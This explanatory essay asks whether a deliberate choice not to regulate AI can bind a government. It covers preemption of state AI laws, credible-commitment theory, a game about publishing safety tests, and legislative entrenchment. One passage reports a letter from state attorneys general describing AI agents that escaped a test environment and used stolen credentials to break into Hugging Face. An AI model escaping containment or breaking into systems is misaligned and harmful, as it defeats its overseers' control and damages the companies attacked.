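# Can a deliberate choice not to regulate be a binding safety policy?

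## What it means to make a promise not to act binding

Non-regulation is a public body's deliberate decision to leave an activity free of specific rules. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can make a similar promise, called restraint, by announcing that they will not train, release or use a system that they are able to build. In both cases the promisor forgoes an action but keeps the ability to take it. Anyone who relies on the promise has to guess whether it will hold once the promisor's interests change.

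### Four ways of not regulating

An activity may have no rules because nobody in authority ever considered it. In that case nobody has promised anything, and a legislature that takes up the matter next year isn't reversing a decision. If a body considers the question and decides against rules, it has made a choice, often with reasons on the record, although it can usually choose again. A regulator may also leave existing rules in place and decline to enforce them. Those rules remain law, so a successor can enforce them, and so can private parties where the law lets them sue. Or a legislature may pass a law that forbids regulators from making rules, which is itself a kind of regulation.

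Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described it as a wider framework that would also write existing federal programs into law. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override would cover only state laws related to AI development.

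Deadlock fits none of these descriptions well. By late September 2026, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress looked unlikely to act on the wider dangers of AI before the November elections, and the only measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned electricity costs. After so much debate, the gap was not an oversight. But Congress had not decided against rules either, so a company that took its inaction as a promise would have been relying on a commitment no one had made.

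### Who has the power to make rules

Positive authority is a power, granted by law, to make or enforce rules on a subject. US states have a great deal of it because they hold a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, which the Supreme Court calls the police power. The federal government lacks this general power, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*. A federal agency can regulate AI only if a statute authorizes it to, so an agency without such a statute gives up no authority when it promises not to regulate AI.

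Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. This power rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation displaces state law. It is implied when the structure and purpose of the federal law show that Congress meant to displace state law, for instance because federal rules fill a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or because a state rule obstructs a federal goal. Preemption therefore depends largely on which legal instrument a federal body uses. A statute passed by Congress ranks highest. An agency rule ranks below it and has legal force only within the power that a statute grants. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and must also have a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Guidance, in which an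 agency explains how it reads or plans to apply the law, ordinarily creates no new duties for anyone outside the agency.

The privacy group EPIC bases its campaign on this ordering. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is too broad for agencies, since Adkins and colleagues count regulations among the federal laws that can preempt state law. It would be more accurate to say that an agency needs Congress to give it that power first.

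A bill can override state rules, create federal ones, or do both. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and give Washington the power to block unsafe models. A bill with only the override would take authority from the states without giving it to anyone else.

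### Who promises, and three senses of "binding"

For any promise not to act, it helps to ask who makes it, who benefits, who can enforce it and what ends it. A government's promise not to make new rules on AI, for example, may come from a legislature, an agency or a president. Developers benefit directly, and the public benefits only if leaving developers alone leads to something good. A developer may be able to enforce the promise in court if a statute or contract gives it a claim. The promise ends on a fixed date or when the government withdraws it.

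A developer's promise not to release a dangerous system benefits the public, and perhaps also rivals who would otherwise feel pressed to hurry. But unless someone has put the promise into a contract or a law, only the developer can enforce it, and the developer can end it by publishing a new version of its policy. Most of the many people who gain from this promise have no standing to complain, whereas the few who gain from the government's promise not to regulate are rich and have plenty of lawyers.

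*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why standing to complain matters to the promisor too. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but it allows the corporation to borrow or sign a contract in the first place, because nobody lends to a party that can walk away from the debt. Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and says one is needed whenever the bargain leaves somebody an incentive to cheat.

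"Binding" can mean three things.

- The law may treat a breach as void. In 1819 the Supreme Court held that the charter of Dartmouth College was a contract, and that New Hampshire could not take control of the college by rewriting it. The state's attempt had no legal effect.
- The law may allow a breach and make the promisor pay for it, as the law of contract commonly does.
- Breaking the promise may cost the promisor more than it gains, whether or not a court is involved. Lost reputation can be enough.

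Private parties can usually get the first two from the state, which enforces their contracts, but no higher authority does the same for the state. The legal scholar Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, traces this worry to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Most legal systems also limit how far a legislature can bind later ones. Levinson replies to Hobbes that governments have substitutes for outside enforcement. They deal with the same partners repeatedly, so they lose future bargains if they break a promise, and they can build institutions that give decisions to people with an interest in keeping it. He concedes that this leaves a similar problem unsolved, because somebody has to keep the institutions in place.

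One piece of evidence in *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) suggests that a government's promise can be quite reliable even when no court can enforce it. Congress set up the Court of Claims to hear claims for money against the federal government, but no court can compel Congress to appropriate the money. Even so, Congress refused to pay only fifteen times in seventy years, which several Supreme Court justices thought was a better record than winners get in private lawsuits. But these were ordinary debts, and the government wanted people to keep doing business with it. A promise not to regulate a dangerous industry may be much harder to keep.

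A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept. Credible commitments are often binding, but a commitment can be credible without being binding. Law gives the example of Robert Walpole's "sinking fund" in eighteenth-century Britain, which persuaded the public that the government would repay the national debt, even though politicians kept taking money from the fund for other purposes.

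### Why a sensible government breaks its word

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government with good aims and full knowledge will break promises. Their example is a flood plain where everyone would be better off if nobody built houses. The government promises not to build dams or levees there. People build houses anyway, because they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the government's best choice. The government then breaks its promise and protects them.

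This is time inconsistency: the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be best when its time comes. The algebra for two periods is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private people, X₁ and X₂ the functions that tie those decisions to policy, and S a measure of how well society does. People act in period one with an eye to period two, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that waits until period two takes x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

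∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The extra term is the effect of expected future policy on what people do now. It is zero only if expectations don't change behavior, or if the change in behavior makes no difference to society. Otherwise, a government that decides as it goes along ends up with a worse result, even though it weighs the whole future correctly at each step, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymakers count the effect of their choices on today's expectations. Kydland and Prescott state explicitly that myopia is not the cause.

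Their other short example, patents, is a closer match for AI. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invent. Patent law therefore promises protection for a fixed term, and few people seriously propose withdrawing it after the invention appears.

### Tying one's own hands

If the problem is future incentives, the remedy is to change them in advance. Schelling gives the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000, but saying so proves nothing. So he gives up some of his freedom by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. This makes his claim true, because at any price above $16,000 he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him worse off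 than if he walked away.

Schelling lists the device's weak points. The seller must be able to see the commitment. A third party who holds the bet may agree to cancel it for a modest sum. Reputation can serve in place of money, but only where both the promise and its breach are public. Vague terms also weaken a promise, as Schelling says they weaken a threat, because the other side can see in advance how the person who made it will argue his way out of it.

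In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss tying hands as one of several costly signals that a country with powerful AI could use to reassure its rivals. A country that ties its hands incurs a penalty only if it breaks its word, and the penalty has to exceed what it could gain by doing so. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Likewise, a fine that deters a small AI developer may not deter the same company when its next model is worth a hundred times as much.

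### A game about publishing safety tests

In a simple hypothetical case, a developer has tested its AI systems for dangers and can publish the results. The government wants to see them and promises to make no new rules if the developer publishes. The developer first decides whether to publish, and the government then keeps or breaks its promise.

| What happens | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
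| The developer does not publish | 0 | 0 |
| The developer publishes and the government keeps its promise | 25 | 20 |
| The developer publishes and the government breaks its promise | −5 | 30 |

Once the tests are public, the government gets 30 from breaking its promise and 20 from keeping it, so it would break the promise. The developer foresees this and publishes nothing, since publishing would leave it with −5 and not publishing leaves it with 0. Both sides end with 0, though neither has lied or miscalculated. If the developer had published and the government had kept its promise, the developer would have had 25 and the government 20.

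If a breach carries a penalty of 15, breaking the promise leaves the government with 15, which is less than the 20 it gets by keeping it, so it keeps its word. The developer can then count on 25 and publishes. The promise is now binding in the sense that the penalty for breaking it exceeds the 10 the government would otherwise gain, so any penalty above 10 would be enough.

Compensation for a breach can lead the developer to publish without making the government keep its promise. Suppose the government must pay the developer a penalty of only 8 if it breaks its promise. The government still prefers to break it, since it gets 22 by doing so and 20 by keeping it. The developer publishes even though it expects this, because the compensation turns its loss of 5 into a gain of 3.

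Then a danger appears, perhaps revealed by the published tests. The danger increases the value of regulating by 50, so the government's payoff from breaking its promise, before any penalty, rises from 30 to 80.

| Penalty for breach | Government breaks promise, no danger | Government breaks promise, danger | Government keeps promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| 100 | −70 | −20 | 20 |

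A penalty of 15 no longer stops the government from regulating, because regulating still yields 65, compared with 20 for not regulating. A penalty of 100 does stop it, because regulating then yields −20, but this leaves unregulated a danger that the government has every reason to regulate. A promise binding enough to keep the government from giving in to temptation can therefore also keep it from regulating when it has good reasons to.

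In general, the government breaks its promise when the danger adds more to the value of regulating than the penalty minus 10. The size of the penalty therefore determines how grave a danger must be before the government regulates. With these numbers, a penalty of 40 would work well because it would prevent an opportunistic breach but still let the government respond to the danger. The developer would also still gain from publishing as long as the probability of danger, *p*, is below five in six, since publishing is worth 25 − 30*p* to the developer on average. However, someone has to choose the penalty before anybody knows how large the danger will be, and for advanced AI the estimates differ enormously.

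A written exception for emergencies brings back Schelling's difficulty with loopholes, because a government that merely regrets its promise can declare an emergency. The exception would need a test that someone other than the government applies.

Law calls the inability to promise convincingly undercommitment, and the fear of a promise that is too strong overcommitment. Law's main example is a dispute over bridges. Massachusetts had chartered a company to build a toll bridge over the Charles River, which made a great deal of money. The legislature later chartered a second bridge 260 feet away, which would become toll-free once its investors had recovered a set return. The owners of the old bridge sued. In 1837 the Supreme Court ruled against them, because their charter had never expressly granted a monopoly and the Court read the ambiguity in the state's favor. Chief Justice Taney feared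 that old turnpike companies would otherwise use their charters to block the railroads. Justice Story, dissenting, answered that nobody would risk money on a public work again if the state could destroy its value at will. Both concerns were reasonable. The ruling kept the state free to adopt a better technology by making its promise worth less than the investors had probably believed.

### When non-regulation counts as a safety policy

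A promise not to regulate can be binding without having anything to do with safety. Governments leave industries alone to encourage investment, to spare companies fifty sets of state rules, or because they doubt their own competence. This may make people safer, but only by luck. Non-regulation counts as a safety policy only when safety is among its stated aims and someone checks whether it is achieved. The stated aim sets a standard by which the policy can fail, and the check shows whether it has. In the publishing game, the government gives up new rules in exchange for test results, so it gains nothing unless someone competent reads them.

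The House draft of June 2026 partly meets the second condition. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would pair the freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. These audits could reveal problems inside a company, but showing whether the freeze had made anyone safer would also require a comparison with what the state laws might have prevented. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Someone would also need the authority to act on the auditors' findings. The Senate draft would provide that authority through its power to block unsafe models, but this would greatly weaken the promise to leave developers alone.

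## The main views on binding non-regulation

Four positions on promises not to act recur in the debate over AI. Some writers want a law that forbids new rules for several years, while others want the states to stay free to make them. A third group, between these two, would postpone heavy rules and use the time to prepare. A fourth group thinks developers and countries can make reliable promises of restraint without a law to enforce them.

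### A fixed-term ban on new rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, proposed a "learning period moratorium" for AI in 2024. He explained the idea to a committee of the House of Representatives in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). Congress would forbid certain new federal, state and local AI rules for a limited time. This would give new kinds of AI room to develop and officials time to learn which problems need rules. Thierer would rather see Congress preempt state AI rules outright, but he doubts that it can agree on what a national policy should contain, and a temporary ban doesn't require that agreement.

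The case for holding off on regulation starts from how little anyone knows about where AI is going. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organization, recommends "strategic forbearance". Forbearance usually means a regulator's formal decision, under a statutory power, not to apply rules that would otherwise apply, but ICLE uses the word for waiting in general. ICLE argues that when regulators understand a technology poorly, their rules tend to both forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones. For instance, a rule that required a clinical trial for every medical chatbot might keep a useful symptom checker off the market and do nothing about a model that can help someone grow a pathogen.

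ICLE also appeals to option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information. A regulator that waits can still write a rule next year, but nobody can recover the costs of a mistaken rule. Mistaken rules also last, because an agency's rule keeps the force of law whether it works or not, whereas a product that nobody wants disappears from the market. ICLE therefore wants future AI rules to carry expiry dates. It denies that waiting means doing nothing, since agencies would meanwhile grant waivers, run pilot programs and watch how AI systems fail in practice, then write rules for the problems they find. The model is the American learning period for private spaceflight, which began in 2004.

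Existing law protects people during the wait. Fraud, discrimination and the sale of unsafe products remain illegal when they involve AI. ICLE cites the Federal Trade Commission's order against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without having tested whether it could do a lawyer's work. The policy writer Wildeford gives another example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. A political consultant cloned President Biden's voice for automated calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire, and federal regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 law.

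Only some of the arguments for a ban concern safety. One is the worry that early rules will miss the real dangers. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, adds that the United States will be worse at detecting and stopping biological and cyber threats if rules leave it with second-rate AI. AI tools have made it easier to learn how to build biological weapons, and hostile states can use AI in cyberattacks. Thierer (2025), in *AI at a Crossroads*, argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to address the dangers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Thierer would give that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, and is open to light federal rules on transparency or liability.

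Frazier expects early rules to slow innovation by shielding large companies, which can afford to comply, from new competitors. The large companies would then have less reason to try disruptive ideas, and because inventions build on one another, a slower pace now would mean fewer inventions later. Frazier also doubts that lawmakers will treat a rule as an experiment, even if they describe it as one, because most laws stay in force unless they contain an expiry date.

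ICLE gives an example of a safety rule that could hold back both innovation and safety. American medical device rules are meant for devices with a fixed design, such as pacemakers. A program that reads medical images and improves with use might need a new review for each significant improvement, which could keep it at an earlier, less accurate version. The regulator has tried to solve this by letting manufacturers specify changes in advance.

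The patchwork complaint is about having fifty sets of rules, so it would apply even if each set were sensible. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, pointed out that American legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in little more than four months, the vast majority of them in the states. One of these, New York's RAISE Act, would have required annual outside inspections of AI developers. If several states copied it, developers might need different auditors in each state, measuring different things. State bills also have different definitions of basic terms such as "high-risk", and even of AI itself. ICLE cites an estimate that a similar patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years.

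Frazier thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. The Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets standards for raising pigs whose pork is sold in the state. Farmers could in theory raise only some of their pigs to those standards. But AI developers don't train a separate model for each state, so a California rule on training would change the model that everyone gets, including people with no vote in California.

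The proposals differ in what they would forbid. Frazier's model bill would stop states for three years from regulating how developers train and distribute AI, unless a state obtained a waiver. States could still regulate how people use AI, for example in schools or policing. ICLE would preempt state laws on the design, development, training and testing of models, and would let federal agencies set performance standards in their own fields. A draft law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would ban four kinds of state AI law for three years, including laws on algorithmic pricing and discrimination. It would also create federal transparency duties that outlast the ban. Frazier and Thierer want Congress to act at once to take regulatory power away from states and cities, and treat the details of any federal rules as secondary.

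### Keeping the power to protect the public

*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) objects to banning state rules before Congress has passed its own. It argues that Congress has done almost nothing about AI, so a ban would block the only legislatures that have acted. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, think the states' great advantage is that they move quickly and are close to their residents. States can try different rules, compare the results and give Congress something to copy. Sanders and Schneier argue that under a ban, companies could still lobby the federal government, but state representatives could do nothing for the people who live with the consequences.

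Sanders and Schneier reject the complaint that state laws would create a patchwork of rules. Makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and AI companies already comply with European rules that are much more onerous than any American state's. They also don't accept that rules must slow invention. Drug companies kept inventing drugs under regulation, and regulation made them invent ones that are safe and that work. Sanders and Schneier worry most about the concentration of power in a few enormous AI companies, and they see the states as the only effective check on it for now.

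State attorneys general from both parties, who enforce consumer protection law, have made a similar case. Their national association, NAAG (2025), reports that 36 of them told Congress in November 2025 that a ban would stop states from responding to scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with AI, especially when the victims are children or elderly people. New York's Letitia James, one of the leaders, wanted every state to be able to make and enforce its own AI rules (Insurance Journal, 2025).

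By September 2026 the attorneys general had moved on to larger dangers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) announced a letter from 26 of them. It described how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers asked Congress to require federal oversight of safety testing and government investigations of incidents, with the findings made public. They also wanted any federal law to preserve state laws and let state officials enforce the federal protections.

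Some defenders of state power would accept good federal standards in its place. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, Colorado's attorney general agreed that such standards should replace state law in most areas, provided that state attorneys general could enforce them. He opposed removing the state rules before those standards existed. Colorado later signed the 2026 letter, which opposes preemption more firmly.

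Past practice supports Weiser's sequence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and that writing the federal rule often shows which state powers need to be removed. In March 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* described a consensus against preempting state AI laws without a national framework, although people still disagreed about what the framework should contain. The drafts that Kelley and Stan described later that year both included federal measures alongside preemption.

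The rule against entrenchment, a more general principle, supports the same side. A legislature entrenches a law when it tries to stop later legislatures from changing it by the ordinary procedure. The rule's defenders argue that each legislature gets its authority from the voters who elected it, so a past majority has no better claim to decide than a present one. They add that new dangers appear that the earlier legislature couldn't have foreseen. Chief Justice Taney raised a similar worry about old turnpike charters in the bridge case. On this view, a government holds its protective powers on the public's behalf and has no right to sell them or give them away.

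The principle allows an ordinary ten-year ban on AI rules, because Congress could repeal it by majority vote the following year. But the principle would count against a ban that required a two-thirds majority for repeal, and against a contract that promised a company permanent freedom from AI rules.

### Holding back while getting ready

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree with ICLE that heavy rules written now would probably be bad. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. But Winter and Bullock disagree with ICLE about what else a government must do to keep its options open.

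Their argument has four assumptions. AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. A government needs years to become capable of providing that oversight. If these assumptions are true, a government that merely waits is losing options, because it will lack the facts and staff to write good rules when it needs them. Developers should also want the government to prepare, since an ignorant government is more likely to react harshly.

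Winter and Bullock take the libertarian position seriously. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But hardly anyone would defend a free market in nuclear weapons, and they expect very powerful AI to have military uses that may be just as significant. Their plan aims to keep the burden on innovation small. Its "radical" part is that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, accepting even a 95% chance of wasting the money because so much is at stake.

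Many of their proposals would give the government information. Developers would publish some facts about safety and report more sensitive ones confidentially to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Once reporting works, auditors would check whether a developer's safety plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it. ICLE disagrees sharply, arguing that safety protocols, disclosures and audits correlate little with safety.

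Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. They mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and could have done great harm. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, protects people who report catastrophic risks only if managing those risks is part of their job. A bipartisan bill in Congress would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. Winter and Bullock would also relax antitrust law so that developers can share safety information with one another.

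The government can use this information only if it has people who understand it. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a basis in statute, a wider mandate and more money. Britain funds its AI Security Institute at roughly ten times CAISI's level, and they think even that is far too little. They also want Congress to subsidize independent organizations that test models. They would let agencies pay more and hire faster, and set up a "reserve corps" of industry experts to advise agencies in an emergency. They would also have the government write detailed security standards for developers and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. If a foreign power steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no domestic regulator can control how they are used.

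Most of the legal powers they propose would go unused until a specified event triggers them. An if-then rule, for example, might take effect only when a model first passes a test of some dangerous ability. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models a law covers, because agencies can change a definition faster. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

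One objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk, but would control it through oversight by elected officials rather than by keeping regulators weak. They don't propose wider emergency powers. They think the Pentagon had recently abused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, and they don't want to give future governments more such powers.

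Winter and Bullock treat state law as one of the options worth preserving. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and they think the Senate was right. They think federal rules should replace state rules of the same kind, so a federal transparency law would preempt state transparency laws and leave other state laws in place. They would accept a federal decision that some area needs no rules, as long as Congress makes it before displacing state law.

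### Promises that are costly to break

A promise can also be credible without a legislature. Schelling's house buyer made a promise credible with a bet, and Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to rival countries. Wildeford makes the case for AI developers. In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks, most without being legally required to. In these documents, a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

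Wildeford sees several ways such a promise can constrain a company. A public promise gives customers, journalists and officials a standard to hold the company to, though this works only if people are paying attention. If the company drops the promise, the public may be outraged and the government may respond with a law that the company likes less.

Courts can also turn a voluntary practice into something close to a duty. In a negligence case, the court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, and it often looks at what similar companies do. Suppose most developers start testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks before they release it. If one developer skips the test and its model then helps someone shut down a hospital, that developer will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. It may be liable even if no law required the test and it never promised to run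 one.

Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for good laws. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and regulators later built formal rules on them. Trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works before the law requires it. Wildeford contrasts this with America's National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can delay clean energy projects for years, harming the environment that Congress meant to protect. A company can revise a foolish promise much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Wildeford considers this flexibility a strength, but recognizes that it also makes backsliding easy, and thinks binding rules will probably have to follow voluntary promises.

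### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

- Can a government bind its successors? Defenders of the rule against entrenchment think it shouldn't be able to. But a law can last a long time without any special protection. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they expect a broad ban on state rules to be very hard to reverse. Thierer and Frazier rely on the end date to limit the damage if a ban proves mistaken.

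- Can one body's inaction bind another? The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Frazier and Thierer take this to mean that Congress should lead on AI even if it puts off making rules of its own. The attorneys general think the states should keep their powers.

- Do exemptions hold? ICLE suggests that agencies announce which conduct they won't pursue, and that they promise not to act against companies that follow specified practices. A company that relies on such a promise needs to know whether the agency's next head can withdraw it, and whether anyone else can still sue.

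- Do promises survive competition? Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would be better off if everyone were careful but each can gain by cutting corners. In 2025 Google dropped a promise from 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and cited competition among its reasons. Winter and Bullock add that an association of AI companies has no legal authority over a member that defects, however good its standards are. Supporters of voluntary promises need reputation, lawsuits and the threat of regulation to cost a company more than it could gain by breaking its word.

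- Is it safe to wait? ICLE expects regulators to learn from failures as they occur, and Frazier thinks that acting early could itself be dangerous if it weakens the country's defenses. Wildeford recalls a dam in Pennsylvania that collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to the state's first dam safety law. If the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to write the law. Winter and Bullock worry about smaller disasters as well, because a government that starts hiring experts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

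## Whether a government can bind its successors not to regulate

One legislature may not bind the next. In the nineteenth century, the Ohio legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but the Supreme Court applied this principle and allowed a later legislature to move the seat. A later Congress could likewise repeal a ban on AI rules by an ordinary vote, even if the ban required a two-thirds majority for repeal. Congress might not even have to repeal the ban, because when two statutes conflict and no reading can reconcile them, courts apply the later one. A new AI safety law could therefore override the ban by contradicting it.

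The British Parliament is in the same position. It can make or repeal any law, so it can't make one that a later Parliament can't repeal. Law compares this to the puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. In 2005, Law expected British courts to accept a statute taking the country out of the European Union, whatever earlier Parliaments had agreed to, and Britain left in 2020.

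A government with unlimited power may have to pay more to borrow. In the seventeenth century the English Crown seized bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and lenders charged kings more interest than they charged rich subjects. After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorize taxes. On one influential account, lenders then trusted the Crown enough to lend it far more at lower rates, although other historians doubt that rates fell so quickly. Legally, the revolution only moved the problem, because unlimited power passed from the king to Parliament.

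### The argument for letting legislatures bind each other

Most American legal scholars accept the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the rule has no good basis and that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within the Constitution's other limits.

Posner and Vermeule give the example of a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority for repeal. A later majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by applying the requirement to its own repeal as well. A majority might instead leave the statute alone and order the park police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that people try to evade tax laws and constitutions in the same way, and officials still manage to apply them.

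They see uses for entrenchment. A government that could protect its debts from repeal by a simple majority might borrow more cheaply. A government could also entrench a large military budget to convince an enemy of its resolve. Without that option, it might station troops abroad instead, which later majorities could like even less.

Posner and Vermeule answer the objection that all legislatures should have equal power by saying that every legislature would have the same right to bind its successors. They also point to laws with expiry dates, which are widely accepted. Such a law stops a later Congress from keeping a policy by doing nothing, much as an entrenched law stops it from ending a policy by majority vote. But a later majority can renew an expired law by an ordinary vote, which weakens the comparison.

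Another of their examples is harder to answer. A legislature that dislikes bicycles could tear up the park's concrete paths and lay gravel. Later majorities would then have to pay for new concrete before anyone could cycle there. Nobody thinks this is unconstitutional, so it is unclear why a voting rule should be. One possible answer is that a majority can still reverse the gravel policy by choosing to pay, whereas a two-thirds requirement can leave a majority with no way to act. The law of government contracts relies on much the same distinction.

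### The replies

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) defend the rule as part of the original meaning of the Constitution. They argue that the framers adopted a British and American tradition against entrenchment, and they cite early comments by James Madison. Posner and Vermeule cite Madison in support of the opposite view, because he once listed laws that the legislature can't revoke as a separate class of political act.

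Their structural argument is easier to assess. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes them as saying that a Senate rule against tax increases would work exactly like a constitutional ban. A constitutional amendment normally requires two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. If a bare majority could entrench a statute, it could get much of the effect of an amendment without that support. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute is a weaker instrument, since it can't give the government new powers or take away constitutional rights. That is true, but an entrenched statute could keep a company free of safety rules without doing either.

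As a matter of policy, Rappaport and McGinnis would presume in favor of "symmetric" entrenchment, in which a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal. Suppose 51 senators pass a ban on AI rules that 67 must vote to lift. Those 51 have protected their preference from a future majority just as large. If passing the ban also took 67 votes, it would have to appeal to people with different interests, so it would probably be a better law. Rappaport and McGinnis are describing what a good constitution would allow, since they think the present one forbids both versions of the ban.

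Posner and Vermeule argue that an entrenched law would bind later legislatures, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce it. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, contends that this omission makes their case incoherent. Enforcement would matter to an AI developer, which would be relying on an entrenched ban on regulation to defeat a later statute in court.

In *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, Doran (2018) doubts that strict entrenchment is possible in Congress. The Constitution lets each house determine its own rules, so Congress decides for itself whether it has validly passed a law. If a simple majority repealed an entrenched ban on regulation and declared the repeal valid, the repeal would stand.

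### Making repeal harder without forbidding it

Doran is more interested in "soft" entrenchment, which makes a policy harder to change but leaves a majority free to change it. Every statute has some of this effect, since repealing it takes time and votes. Congress can also seek it deliberately, as it did in 2011 when it capped much of federal spending for ten years and provided for automatic cuts if later Congresses exceeded the caps. Later Congresses had to pass laws to relax the caps, but this was evidently a small obstacle when members of both parties wanted to spend more, and they did so in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

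A ban on AI rules could also copy a clause from the National Emergencies Act, under which a later law overrides the act only if that law refers to the act and declares that it does so. Such a clause would prevent a vaguely worded safety law from accidentally repealing the ban. But a majority determined to regulate could still repeal the ban in one sentence.

Levinson and Sachs find such practical obstacles throughout ordinary politics, but the obstacles can weaken over time. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that if voters keep moving in one direction, entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as ordinary law and less popular. If public worry about AI rose year after year, an entrenched ban on regulating it might delay new rules but not prevent them.

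These difficulties also raise the question of why a majority determined enough to override a statute doesn't override the constitution too. Levinson thinks the courts alone can't explain this, because they have no army or money of their own, and the people who do must have some reason to obey judges. Madison worried that written rights would be only "parchment barriers" once a majority turned against them. Like Levinson in the reply to Hobbes, Madison wanted to give the decisions to people with an interest in keeping the promise.

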